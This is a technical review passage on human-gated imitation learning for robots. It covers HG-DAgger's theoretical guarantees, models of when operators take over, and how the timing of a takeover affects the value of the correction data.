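Their theorem extends DAgger's argument to any such loss, measured on the states that the policy itself brings about. A no-regret learner produces at least one policy whose loss is at most ε_N + γ_N, for the same reason as before. Three corollaries follow:

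1. A learner that uses only the first loss becomes nearly as good as its type of policy can be at staying in the good-enough region. A yes-or-no signal, such as an emergency stop, is enough.
2. A learner that uses only the second loss becomes nearly as good as possible at imitating recoveries. But it may do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the need for them. Spencer and colleagues put HG-DAgger in this group.
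3. A learner that uses both does nearly as well as possible on their weighted sum.

"Nearly as good as possible" means nearly as good as the best available policy. If no available policy can both stay in the region and copy the recoveries, the loss can still be large under the third corollary. All three corollaries also assume that the operator reacts the instant the robot leaves the region, and the first and third need a rule for deriving labels from the times when the operator does not intervene.

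### The center and the edge of the road

A road with only two positions, the center and the edge, shows how the case in the second corollary can arise. At the center, the car can stay there by going straight, or drift to the edge. At the edge, it can steer back to the center or leave the road. The operator is content while the car is at the center. Whenever the car reaches the edge, the operator takes over, steers it back to the center, and lets go.

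Suppose the first policy drifts at the center. In a run of 100 steps starting there, the car spends 50 steps at the center and 50 at the edge. The operator takes over 50 times and produces 50 labels, all for steering back from the edge. The next policy learns this perfectly, so its loss on the interventions is zero. But none of the labels cover the center, so nothing stops the policy from still drifting there, and the operator will have to take over another 50 times in the next run. Without the operator, the car would weave between the center and the edge forever.

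DAgger would have collected 50 more labels from the same run, all of them "at the center, go straight". One round of those labels would fix the problem.

Spencer and colleagues give a more formal counterexample in an appendix to the journal version, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*. A robot starts at a junction where it can go left or right. Going left brings it to a second junction, which the operator doesn't consider good enough, so the operator takes over there and goes left. The table lists the four possible policies, with one penalty point for each bad state or wrongly copied action:

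| First junction | Second junction | Penalty for bad states | Penalty for not copying the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

For a learner that uses only the last column, three policies are tied. One of them needs a takeover in every run, and the other two never do. So the example proves that learning from interventions alone doesn't guarantee a policy that avoids takeovers, but it doesn't show that such a learner will usually fail. The learner could still choose one of the two better policies by luck, or because of how the policy generalizes from one state to another.

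### What the initial demonstrations add

Both examples leave out HG-DAgger's initial demonstrations, which stay in the training set. Kelly and colleagues expect the demonstrations to teach the policy the normal path and the interventions to teach it to return to that path. On the two-position road, a single demonstration would include "at the center, go straight" and break the tie. A demonstration would also break the tie at the first junction of the appendix example, where an operator who knows the costs would presumably go right.

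The second corollary therefore applies to a stripped-down HG-DAgger, and the published algorithm is better. How much better depends on how well the demonstrations and interventions together cover the situations the robot reaches when nobody intervenes. If each situation's share of the new policy's own driving is at most K times its share of the training data, then the policy's error rate on the states it visits is at most K times its error rate on the training distribution. With K at 5 and a training error of 0.1%, the policy errs in at most 0.5% of the states it visits. If the robot reaches a situation that is missing from the data, no value of K satisfies the condition, and the bound no longer applies.

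Such a hole could arise if a skilled demonstrator stays near the center of the lane and a patient operator waits until the car is close to the edge. Neither provides an example of a car that is halfway to the edge and heading outward. The operator passes through the halfway point when steering back, but the car is then heading inward, and heading was one of the inputs to Kelly and colleagues' policy. Whether the policy responds correctly when the car is heading outward depends on how it generalizes. An operator who takes over earlier, or a demonstrator who sometimes wanders off course and corrects it, would provide the missing examples.

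The policy also has to be able to fit both the demonstrations and the interventions. If its inputs don't let it distinguish two situations in which the human acted differently, it tends to learn the more common label, so the proportions of the two kinds of data matter. In Kelly and colleagues' driving study, demonstrations still made up at least half of the final data. Spencer and colleagues gave HG-DAgger only one demonstrated run before the interventions began, which may help explain why their small car learned to avoid collisions but kept weaving.

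Teams that drop the demonstrations lose this protection entirely. That may be why performance on two tasks collapsed when Yu and colleagues trained only on one robot's corrections.

### A gate that does have a guarantee

With a sufficiently good gate, a learner can do well without labels for every state. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, analyze an idealized gate that knows how much each action matters in the long run. At every step it compares the learner's action with the expert's, assuming that the expert would act from then on. If the learner's action would lose more than a threshold c in future reward, the expert takes over. The learned policy's total shortfall is then at most

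c × T + δ × ε × T²

where δ (delta) is the share of steps at which the loss would exceed the threshold, and ε is the learner's error rate on the states where the expert stepped in. With c at zero and δ at 1, the expert always drives and the formula reduces to the behavior cloning bound. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 1,000. If a threshold of 0.002 lets the expert step in at only 1% of steps, the bound drops to 2 + 10 = 12. Liu and colleagues show that when large losses are rare enough, a suitable threshold makes the shortfall grow roughly in proportion to T, even without DAgger's requirement that the expert can recover cheaply from any mistake.

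This is consistent with the two-position road example, because the ideal gate would act earlier. Drifting from the center makes the outcome worse, so the expert would take over before the car left the center and provide the missing label. A human operator usually sees the drift only once it has begun.

The derivation also assumes that retraining leaves the policy unchanged wherever the expert didn't step in. A lookup table would satisfy this, but a neural network might not, since training it on hard turns at the edge can change how it steers at the center. Keeping the demonstrations in the data makes such changes less likely but can't rule them out. Liu and colleagues consider human gates unreliable because people behave too randomly, so they have software apply the threshold instead.

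### Low regret and good policies

Even DAgger's full guarantee is limited, because it compares the learner with one fixed policy. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2019) calls this static regret. Dynamic regret is stricter because it compares each round's policy with the best policy for that round.

They illustrate the difference with a car that is good at lane keeping and bad at avoiding collisions. Suppose nine rounds of training are on quiet roads and a tenth is in heavy traffic, where half of the states are near-collisions. Policy A is always right in lane-keeping states but wrong in half of the near-collisions. Policy B is right in every near-collision but wrong in 10% of lane-keeping states.

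| Policy | Error on quiet roads | Error in heavy traffic | Average over ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0% | 25% | 2.5% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |

A learner that always uses A has zero static regret because A has the lower average. But in the heavy-traffic round it does 20 percentage points worse than B would have, which adds to its dynamic regret. Dynamic regret matters more to someone who plans to use the car in a busy city.

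Low dynamic regret is harder to achieve, and no algorithm can guarantee it in general. Lee and colleagues cite Cheng and Boots (2018), who proved that DAgger may fail to settle on a policy with low loss even though its static regret vanishes. DAgger does converge if the states the robot visits change gradually enough as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues use a similar condition to bound dynamic regret, and they propose a method that adjusts a penalty during training to help satisfy that condition. In simulated balancing and walking tasks, the method reduced both dynamic regret and the policy's tendency to jump back and forth between rounds.

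Human gating may make the data less likely to change gradually between rounds. A tiny change in steering can be enough to make the operator step in, which changes the rest of the run. Operators may also become stricter or more relaxed between rounds, which changes the data even if the policy stays the same. Both kinds of regret also compare the learner only with policies it could have learned, so they can be low even when all of those policies are poor.

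### What theory says about combining demonstrations and corrections

Recent work also makes behavior cloning look better than the T² bound suggests. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) starts from a result by Foster, Block and Misra. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner chooses from B possible policies, one of which is the expert's. With N demonstrated runs, the cloned policy then falls short of the expert's total reward by at most roughly R × log(B) / N, where R is the largest total reward a run can have. Task length affects this bound only through R, and no interactive method can improve on the bound in general if labeling effort is measured in complete runs.

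But longer runs contain more labels, and somebody has to provide each of them. Li and Zhang therefore count labeled states. Their algorithm STAGGER lets the current policy drive, picks one random state from the run, asks the expert what to do there, and updates the policy. With N such labels, its shortfall is roughly at most

μ × T × log(B) / N

where μ (mu) plays the same role as Ross and colleagues' u. For the same number of labels, the behavior cloning bound has R in place of μ. If R is 1,000 and one mistake costs at most 5, STAGGER's bound is 200 times lower. It remains lower as long as an interactive label costs less than about 200 times as much as a demonstration label. In simulated walking and running tasks the advantage was much smaller, though STAGGER matched or beat behavior cloning on several of them with half as many labels.

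Li and Zhang's second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, starts with demonstrations, as HG-DAgger does. It keeps only the policies that agree with every demonstration, then narrows them down with interactive labels. Li and Zhang prove that its guarantee is not much worse than the better of the guarantees from demonstrations alone and interactive labels alone. They also construct a task in which combining the two is far better than using either alone.

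In that task, an agent moves along the edge of a cliff, where any mistake is fatal. Occasionally it is on a safe slope instead, where a wrong move takes it to a rest area that it can't leave until it learns the way out. The demonstrations cover the cliff edge well, but they never show the rest area because the expert never makes the wrong move on the slope. A learner with only demonstrations therefore gets stuck there, while one with only interactive labels keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen enough of the edge. With both, the agent learns enough from the demonstrations to stay alive until it reaches the rest area, where it can learn to leave from a label or two.

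This is good theoretical support for starting with demonstrations and correcting the policy later, but it doesn't cover HG-DAgger's gate. STAGGER and WARM-STAGGER get labels for random states from the policy's own runs, including states where nothing is wrong. Li and Zhang also leave open how to measure the expert effort in short corrective stretches, which may take less effort per state than single labels.

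Their random sampling could be added to human gating with little extra work. After each supervised run, the engineers could pick a few random moments when the robot was in control and ask the operator what they would have done. Together with the interventions, these labels would give an estimate of the policy's error on all supervised states, and the bound of 2p would then limit how much worse the policy could be alone. The operator would answer without feeling the effect of each command, but only for a handful of frames.

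## What makes an operator take over?

Simulating human-gated learning or interpreting recordings of it requires a model of when people take over. The best evidence so far suggests that people react to a robot that has stopped making progress, and much less to a single bad action. Most of that evidence comes from eight people who supervised simulated robots.

These models matter because teams often develop learning algorithms with simulated operators. Real operators are slow and expensive, while a program can supervise any number of training runs. But if the program takes over when a person wouldn't, the team may develop an algorithm that works well with the program but badly with people.

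### Leaving the permitted set

In the simplest model, from Kelly and colleagues, the operator takes over when the state x is outside the permitted set P. This doesn't explain what puts a state outside P. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) proposes that when a supervisor watches a team of robots avoid obstacles, the supervisor's safe set depends on how large an obstacle looks to them and how they believe the robots move. Someone who underestimates how sharply a robot can turn will expect a crash while the robot still has plenty of room to turn.

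The proposed remedy is to estimate the supervisor's safe set from earlier interventions and make the robots turn away from detected obstacles at that set's edge. If a robot crosses the edge, the supervisor can infer that the robot hasn't detected the obstacle, so stepping in is not a false alarm.

### Comparing actions

An operator could also compare what the robot does with what they would do themselves. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use this idea for their simulated operators. They measure an action by its value Q(x, a), which is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state x and following some reference policy from then on. Later rewards count for less. The probability of a takeover is

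95% if Q(x, operator's action) > Q(x, robot's action) + δ, and 5% otherwise

Here δ is the operator's tolerance, and 95% is a typical setting. The operator judges the robot against one policy but may correct it with a worse one. This is realistic because people can often see that a robot is about to drop a cup without being able to steer it any better themselves.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not fully represent real people. One problem is the 5% chance, which would make the simulated operator interrupt even a flawless robot about every two seconds if the robot acts ten times a second.

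The formula also lets the operator see the robot's action before deciding. Real operators have to decide earlier, so Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace the robot's action with the operator's mental model of the robot, meaning what they expect it to do. If the operator would take action a, the probability of a takeover is

Φ(Q(x, a) − expected value of the robot's action − c)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. This is a probit model. The constant c stands for the effort of taking over. If c is 1, an operator whose action is worth 2 more than the robot's expected action takes over with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. The probability falls to 50% if the advantage is 1, and to 16% if there is no advantage.

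Korkmaz and Bıyık illustrate the model with a robot moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a countertop. The operator is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because a mistake would do more damage. The decision also depends on what the operator expects the robot to do, since an operator who trusts it to stop in time has no reason to step in.

Nobody knows a real operator's Q, so the model assumes that the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value. The difference in value between two actions is then the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. For example, an action that the operator would choose ten times as often as another is worth about 2.3 more, the natural logarithm of 10. With this assumption, the software can learn the operator's policy and mental model together from recordings, without a reward function.

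In one study, ten people supervised a robot arm as it tried to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, and they intervened about 30 to 40% of the time. The probit model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting "no intervention". But Korkmaz and Bıyık set c separately for each task, from 3 in a lunar-landing game to 150 for pressing a button, partly because the log-probabilities have different scales, so c doesn't measure how much effort a takeover requires.

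They also assume that the operator's mental model is accurate. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a significant gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned, and reports that watching the robot only partly closes it. Human-gated training could keep reopening that gap, because the policy changes after every round. For example, an operator may take over early when the robot reaches the sleeve it used to twist, even though the latest policy handles it well.

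### Adding up the recent past

All these models base the decision to take over only on the current state. A gripper hovering above a can may be in the same state after one second as after ten, but many operators would leave it alone at first and take over later. Korkmaz and Bıyık list this as a limitation, since people often wait to see whether a robot recovers.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the operator a memory of the last w steps:

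take over if the sum of the robot's errors over the last w steps > α

With a threshold α of 3 and a window of 30 steps, one error of 3.5 causes an immediate takeover. Errors of 0.2 per step cause one after 16 steps, when their sum reaches 3.2. Errors of 0.05 per step never cause one, because 30 of them add up to only 1.5. A distracted or trusting operator has a higher α and takes over later.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, look at progress instead. V(x) is the value of a state, the total reward to expect from there under a good policy. Their model compares the current value with the value k steps earlier:

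higher takeover probability if V(xₜ) − V(xₜ₋ₖ) < m, and a lower one otherwise

Here m is the least progress that satisfies the operator. Suppose success is worth 1, reduced by 1% for each step needed to reach it. A robot that is 100 perfect steps from success is then in a state worth about 0.37. Ten good steps raise the value to 0.40, but ten steps of hovering leave it at 0.37, and this lack of progress may prompt a takeover. A robot that drops the can makes negative progress, so the same rule covers failures.

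Accumulated error and stalled progress are related. If each action's error is the value it loses compared with the best action, the errors in a window add up to roughly the progress a perfect robot would have made minus the progress this robot made. The models differ mainly in how they treat distance. Ten perfect steps raise the value by about 0.04 when the robot is 100 steps from the goal, but by about 0.09 when it is 20 steps away, so a fixed m is stricter when the robot is far from the goal.

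In some tasks, an alarm can use the same idea as the progress model with a simpler measure of progress than estimated value, such as explored area. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm for a tunnel-exploring robot that goes off if the robot moves less than 4 centimeters in 12 seconds, or if the explored area doesn't grow for 10 seconds.

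### What eight operators did

To find out which model fits real people, Teegavarapu and colleagues recruited eight participants familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot arm on three manipulation tasks while the robot learned by trial and error. They watched the arm from two camera angles and took over with a SpaceMouse. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps.

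The team then trained a reference policy for each task and estimated the value of every state and action, so that they could check what had happened before each takeover. They first compared the value of the robot's action with that of the best available action, and the ratio was nearly the same whether or not the participant was intervening. If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's actions should have looked clearly worse when they intervened.

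Progress over several steps separated the two kinds of moments much better. It was lower before takeovers than elsewhere for every participant and every task. In the example runs the paper plots, the estimated value levels off or falls before the person takes over.

The difference makes sense because one action matters little in a fast control loop. If each step of delay lowers a robot's score by 1%, a robot that hovers for one step falls only 1% behind a perfect robot. After 30 steps of hovering it is 26% behind, although no single action looked much worse than the best one. Comparing single actions might work better on tasks with sudden, irreversible mistakes, such as driving near a cliff.

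The corrections are also evidence against the idea that operators take over because they have a better action ready. The human's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. By the reference estimates, reaching the goal after a typical intervention action would take 3.16 times as long as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of interventions ended in a state further from success than where they began.

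These figures may understate how well the participants did, because a task can have several good solutions. If the reference policy grasps an object from the left, a sensible attempt to grasp it from the right can count as a detour. The progress estimates have the same problem, since a robot trying an unusual but workable approach may appear to have stalled.

A more serious worry is that the finding may partly reflect what participants were told to look for. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot's behavior unsuccessful or its progress insufficient, and they may have been following an instruction to do so.

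### How well the progress model predicts takeovers

The team chose k and m by testing many combinations against human recordings, and used the same values for every person and task. On held-out recordings, the model had a precision of 17.5%, meaning that people intervened in 17.5% of the moments when it predicted an intervention. Its recall was 60.6%, meaning that it predicted 60.6% of the moments when people intervened.

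The random model's precision implies that people intervened in about 84 of every 1,000 held-out moments. For 1,000 such moments, the published rates work out as follows:

| Model | Predicted interventions | Correct predictions | Missed interventions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stalled progress | 290 | 51 | 33 |
| Worse single action | 331 | 38 | 46 |
| Random, at the human rate | 84 | 7 | 77 |

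The progress model is the best of the three, but more than four out of five of its predictions are wrong. Some of these errors probably come from timing. If a robot stalls for three seconds and the person waits two seconds before intervening, a model that predicts an intervention throughout the stall is wrong for those two seconds. The comparison also leaves out the probit and accumulated-error models. The accumulated-error model might do just as well as the progress model, since accumulated error is so similar to stalled progress.

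Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested whether simulated operators lead to the same conclusions about learning algorithms as real ones. Four people supervised 48 training runs, covering six algorithms on two simulated tasks. These included HG-DAgger, RLIF and two versions of the team's own method, Q-OIL, which encourages the robot to explore near human corrections. The team ranked the algorithms by final success rate and repeated the experiment with simulated operators.

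They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

For six algorithms, the denominator is 210. Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, and swapping two adjacent algorithms lowers it to 0.94. The progress model reproduced the human ranking exactly, so its correlation was 1. The other two simulated operators gave different rankings. The one that reacted to single bad actions favored HG-DAgger, so a team relying on it would have overestimated that algorithm.

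A random ranking of six algorithms has only a 1 in 720 chance of matching perfectly, but those odds overstate the evidence because several of the algorithms are closely related. The order of the bottom two, RLIF and HIL, may also mean little, because both failed to learn within the allotted time when real people supervised them. A correlation of 1.0 means that the rankings match, but the success rates may still differ. The progress model therefore looks like a better stand-in for people when comparing algorithms, but it can't predict when a particular operator will take over.

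### Experience and expectations

Using one setting for everyone also hides differences between people. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded behavior until they intervened by giving the robot a new waypoint, so any difference in when they intervened came from the people.

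Novices said they intervened because they saw the robot stall, come close to an obstacle, or return to an area it had already explored. This fits the progress model quite well. They also intervened earlier than the intermediate and experienced participants, who knew more about robots and gave this one longer to recover on its own. The tunnel the robot was in affected the timing of interventions even more than expertise did.

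Only five participants counted as experienced, and the statistical test seems to treat each person's four missions as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Participants could also intervene only once per mission, so some may have saved their intervention for a real emergency.

The robot's track record also affects people. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 participants each watched a robot arm try to put colored shapes into matching holes 64 times. They could push the arm toward the right hole whenever they liked. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half the participants and 25% for the other half. Participants believed the arm was learning from their corrections, but it followed preset paths.

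The team also varied how the arm moved. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated the direction of travel so an observer could guess the destination early. Illegible motion first headed toward the wrong places.

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot more, correct it later and miss more of its mistakes. They found the opposite:

| Measure | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
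| --- | --- | --- |
| Time until correction, legible motion | 13.6 s | 14.8 s |
| Time until correction, predictable motion | 13.5 s | 14.3 s |
| Failures that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

The gap in timing was about a second, but it came near the end of the movement. With legible motion, people stopped the competent robot with 16% of its path left and the incompetent one with 4% left. There was no such difference with illegible motion, perhaps because people couldn't tell early on where either robot was going. Legibility had no significant effect on how often people misjudged whether a correction was necessary.

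Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue seems a less likely explanation. The incompetent robot needed 48 corrections per session and the competent one only 16, but people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, the reverse of what fatigue would produce.

This conflicts with a common assumption about trust. Zhu and colleagues expect operators to become more tolerant as the policy improves, and they raise the threshold α during training in their experiments. Because they set the increase themselves, their results can't show that it happens naturally. The experienced operators in the tunnel study did wait longer than the novices, but their robot was no better, and the two groups differed in what they knew.

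Both results make sense if operators wait when they think the robot can recover. The tunnel robot got past some of its delays without help, so waiting could be useful. An arm heading for the wrong hole would not correct itself, so there was no reason to wait. In human-gated training, the robot improves while the operator works with it, but neither study followed one operator through that change.

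### Attention and reaction time

A takeover is recorded only after the operator has noticed that something is wrong, decided that the robot won't recover, and moved a hand to the controls. None of these robot studies measures the time for each step separately.

Zhu and colleagues saw all of this when a person supervised their simulated robots. Sometimes the person didn't react in time. At other times they saw a mistake developing slowly and seemed to wait in case the robot recovered, or took over too late to prevent a crash. An operator who looked away and one who was being patient both take over late, so you can't tell them apart from a recording. The team therefore asked the person after each intervention how much error they had been willing to tolerate.

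Takeover times from automated driving can't simply fill this gap. Those experiments often measure from the moment an alarm sounds, but human gating usually has no alarm, and noticing the problem may take longer than reacting to it. Even short delays matter at driving speeds. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the obstacles were 30 meters apart, a distance a car covers in three seconds at 36 kilometers an hour.

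Long sessions can also cause vigilance decline, the tendency to miss more events the longer one watches for them. Missed corrections fell during Wang and colleagues' sessions, but this is weak evidence against vigilance decline. At roughly 15 seconds per trial, the robot moved for only about a quarter of an hour in total, and participants were probably still learning what a failure looked like. Even the competent robot was heading for failure in one trial out of four, which gave people plenty of reason to keep watching. An operator has much less reason to keep watching in the last hour of a shift if the robot fails only twice a day.

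## What do early and late takeovers teach?

A policy seems to learn the most from a takeover that comes at about the moment the robot starts to go wrong. If the operator takes over much earlier, the recording fills up with things the robot can already do. If they take over much later, the recording shows a rescue but may not show how to avoid the trouble. Three experiments are consistent with this, but all used programs in place of human operators. Real operators probably tend to take over too late, since those Teegavarapu and colleagues observed tended to step in after the robot had stopped making progress.

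### What the recording contains

In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to pick up a cable, pass it from one gripper to the other, and plug it into a board. The board stayed in one place during training. When the team moved it, the robot had trouble mainly with plugging in the cable, because it had to line up the connector with a socket in an unfamiliar position.

Suppose an operator takes over this robot at the start of a run, picks up the cable, passes it across and plugs it in. The recording contains the correct insertion at the new position that the policy needs to learn, but much of it shows the pickup and handover, which the policy already does well.

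If the operator waits until the connector begins to drift toward the socket's old position, the recording starts with a small sideways correction, followed by the insertion. The robot reached this point by itself, so the correction applies to a situation it is likely to reach again.

If the operator waits until the connector has jammed against the board, they have to pull it back, realign it and try again. This can teach the policy how to deal with a jam. But HG-DAgger discards the faulty approach because the robot was in control at the time. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar problem with a robot that veers off its path toward a tree. An operator who takes over just before the crash teaches the robot to avoid trees, but not to stay on the path.

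A rescue can also be a poor model for ordinary behavior. Spencer and colleagues ran a test with a small real car and a human driver, and measured jerkiness by how abruptly the steering angle changed. The policy trained with HG-DAgger scored 0.0217, almost twice the human's 0.0114. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted largely of jerky recoveries.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that late takeovers are less effective overall. They also consider the possibility that late takeovers make the policy more robust, because a robot that goes further wrong visits more unusual states and might benefit from practice at recovering from them.

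### A budget of 1,200 actions

An invented example shows how much the timing of a takeover could matter. A task takes 200 steps, and the robot does it reliably except between steps 80 and 130. The team can train on at most 1,200 expert actions. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the expert stays in control from the takeover until the end of the run. An expert action is useful if it shows the correct behavior for the steps where the robot is unreliable.

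If the expert takes over at step 110, the robot has already gone wrong, so the expert first spends 15 steps bringing it back to where it should have been. The expert then does the remaining 20 steps of the weak part and the last 70 steps of the task.

| Takeover | Expert actions per run | Useful actions per run | Runs within the budget | Total useful actions | Useful share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
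| Step 0 | 200 | 50 | 6 | 300 | 25% |
| Step 80 | 120 | 50 | 10 | 500 | 42% |
| Step 110 | 105 | 20 | about 11.4 | about 229 | 19% |

The late takeovers also never cover steps 80 to 110, where the robot goes wrong, so collecting more of them would not fill this gap.

Nobody can time a takeover to exactly step 80, so it matters whether the operator is early or late. Taking over 20 steps early, at step 60, still gives about 429 useful actions, while taking over 20 steps late, with 10 steps of recovery, gives about 327. In this example, an operator who is unsure should take over a little early.

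That advice depends on what the expert does after a late takeover. Suppose the mistake forces them to redo the weak part, as with a jammed connector. After 15 recovery steps, they perform all 50 weak steps and then the last 70. This gives about 444 useful actions, close to 500, plus recovery examples that the other data sets lack. A late takeover therefore loses more when the robot can't go back and try again. A driver who rescues a car at the edge of the road usually drives on, so the recording never shows how to handle the bend where the car went wrong.

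How long the expert keeps control matters at least as much as when they take over. If they handed back control at step 130, a takeover at step 80 would make all 1,200 actions useful. A takeover at step 110 would give about 686 useful actions, still more than a perfectly timed takeover followed by 70 steps of unnecessary driving.

Waiting also has an advantage, because it lets the expert see which runs need help. An expert who takes over at step 80 in every run doesn't know which ones would have failed. If the robot would have completed half of them alone, only 250 of the 500 useful actions come from runs that needed help. By step 110 the mistake has happened, so the expert can take over only in the failing runs, and all 229 useful actions come from those. If the robot fails in fewer than about 46% of runs, late takeovers supply more useful actions from runs that needed help, so the case for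 waiting gets stronger as the robot improves. Examples from runs that would have succeeded still have some value, because a robot that succeeds half the time may have been lucky.

Action counts also don't account for the operator's time. Each 200-step run passes through the weak part once, so taking over at step 0 or step 80 yields the same 50 useful actions. With human gating, an operator who waits until step 80 still has to watch the first 80 steps. Waiting therefore saves some steering but doesn't make collecting useful examples any faster.

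The extra actions from an early takeover can still dilute the correction during training, as Tang and Zhi (2026) argue in *AutoIntervene*. In their system, one third of the training examples come from new interventions and two thirds from older data, however long the interventions are. With the same ratio in the budget example, the useful new actions would make up about 8% of the training examples after takeovers at step 0, 14% after takeovers at step 80, and 6% after takeovers at step 110. Longer training would repeat those actions without adding new ones.

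Engineers who know where the weak part begins could cut the first 80 actions from each early recording, but they can't restore what a late one is missing. Teams that train without the original demonstrations may want to keep the easy stretches, because examples of ordinary behavior could help the policy retain its earlier skills.

### The Target-Aligned Supervision Ratio

Zhao and colleagues turn the useful share into a measure of data quality, the Target-Aligned Supervision Ratio, or TASR:

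TASR = expert actions that correctly show the target behavior / all expert actions kept for training

To use it, a team has to know which behavior the policy needs to learn. Zhao and colleagues arrange this by training a policy under a narrow range of conditions and then changing one thing, such as the pose of the object it has to grasp. They compute TASR in three steps:

1. Take successful expert runs under the changed condition as references, and mark by hand the interval in which the change matters.
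2. Line up each collected recording with a reference run, keeping the order of events but allowing for differences in speed.
3. Count an expert action if its matching point in the reference lies inside the marked interval and the recorded state is close enough to the reference state.

The last column of the budget table is a simple version of TASR. A long stretch of easy behavior lowers it, and so does a recovery that takes the robot far from the reference.

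TASR lets a team compare data sets without training a policy on each one. To test whether it predicts success, Zhao and colleagues ranked four ways of collecting data by TASR and by success after training, in 15 combinations of task and VLA. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 and was positive in 14 of the 15 combinations.

However, one of the four was their own method, which usually ranked first in both rankings. Without it, their published scores give an average correlation of 0.50. The one negative result came from stacking cubes with a model called X-VLA. There, complete demonstrations had the highest TASR but led to the lowest success, while takeovers after a failure led to the highest success. The TASR values of those two data sets were within one percentage point of each other, so the measure barely distinguished them.

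The 15 recovery steps in the budget example don't raise TASR, though they might prevent a later run from failing. TASR also doesn't measure how much of the weak part the data cover. If an expert controlled only steps 110 to 130 of each run, TASR could reach 100% even though the data contained nothing about steps 80 to 110. Outside a controlled experiment, the team may not know where the weak part is.

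### Takeovers at fixed steps

Zhao and colleagues tested takeover timing directly with a simulated robot that opens a drawer, grasps an object and places it at a target. The object was in a pose that the policy hadn't trained on, so the policy was weakest at the grasp. The expert was a program written for the task, which took over at one of six fixed steps and finished the run.

The team kept the successful recordings and fine-tuned a copy of the same policy on each of the six data sets. Every copy trained on the same number of expert actions with the same settings. Success rose from 42% for the copy trained on immediate takeovers to 78% for the copy trained on takeovers at step 80.

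This is a large effect for a change that requires no additional expert actions. It fits the budget example, since an expert who takes over immediately uses much of the budget to open the drawer. But the two data sets also contain different states. An expert who takes over at step 80 starts from wherever the policy has brought the robot, whereas recordings from an immediate takeover contain only states that the expert reached, as in behavior cloning. The later takeover may therefore help partly by reducing covariate shift.

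Cutting the drawer-opening actions out of the complete demonstrations would distinguish between these explanations. If a policy trained on an equal number of the remaining actions also reached 78%, dilution would account for the whole gain. If it stayed near 42%, the starting states would explain the gain.

Zhao and colleagues show the results for the other takeover steps only in a plot, and their discussion stops at step 80. Their broader comparison gives some idea of what later takeovers do. For the same change to the drawer task, they tested a rule that brings in the expert after a predefined sign of failure, as a stand-in for human gating. Success was 35%, compared with 42% from complete demonstrations, and TASR was 13%, compared with 25%. This suggests that taking over too late can be worse than having the expert demonstrate the whole task. However, the failure rule also selects which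 runs the expert helps with, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

Step 80 is specific to this experiment. In another version of the task from Zhao and colleagues, the drawer handle moves and the object stays the same. The policy then needs help opening the drawer, so an expert who waited until step 80 would probably miss much of what the policy had to learn. A fixed takeover step works only if the weak part comes at roughly the same time in every run. In practice, an operator or a software gate like the one Zhao and colleagues propose has to detect the weak part.

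### Delay after an error

Zhu and colleagues varied how long the expert waited before taking over once the robot began making errors. They used Humanoid, a simulated human-like body that has to move forward without falling. People find it too difficult to control, so an expert policy supplied the corrections. The policy took over when its recent disagreements with the robot totaled more than a threshold, so higher thresholds generally meant longer delays.

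They trained HG-DAgger on three data sets of equal size, which differed in their average delay. The values after ± are standard deviations:

| Average delay | Reward | "Term." |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 4165 ± 194 | 2.14 ± 0.72 |
| Average | 3714 ± 310 | 4.33 ± 1.79 |
| High | 3343 ± 323 | 6.69 ± 1.89 |

Reward was 11% lower with average delay than with low delay, and 20% lower with high delay. The gap between average and high delay is only slightly larger than one standard deviation, so its exact size is less clear than the overall drop in reward as delay increases.

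The last column, "Term.", is harder to interpret because Zhu and colleagues don't state its unit. The heading is short for termination, which in Humanoid normally means that the body has fallen and the run has ended early. In the paper's driving experiments, the same heading refers to a rate between 0 and 1, but the values here are too large for that and could be percentages or counts. Either way, the policy trained on high-delay data had about three times as many terminations as the one trained on low-delay data.

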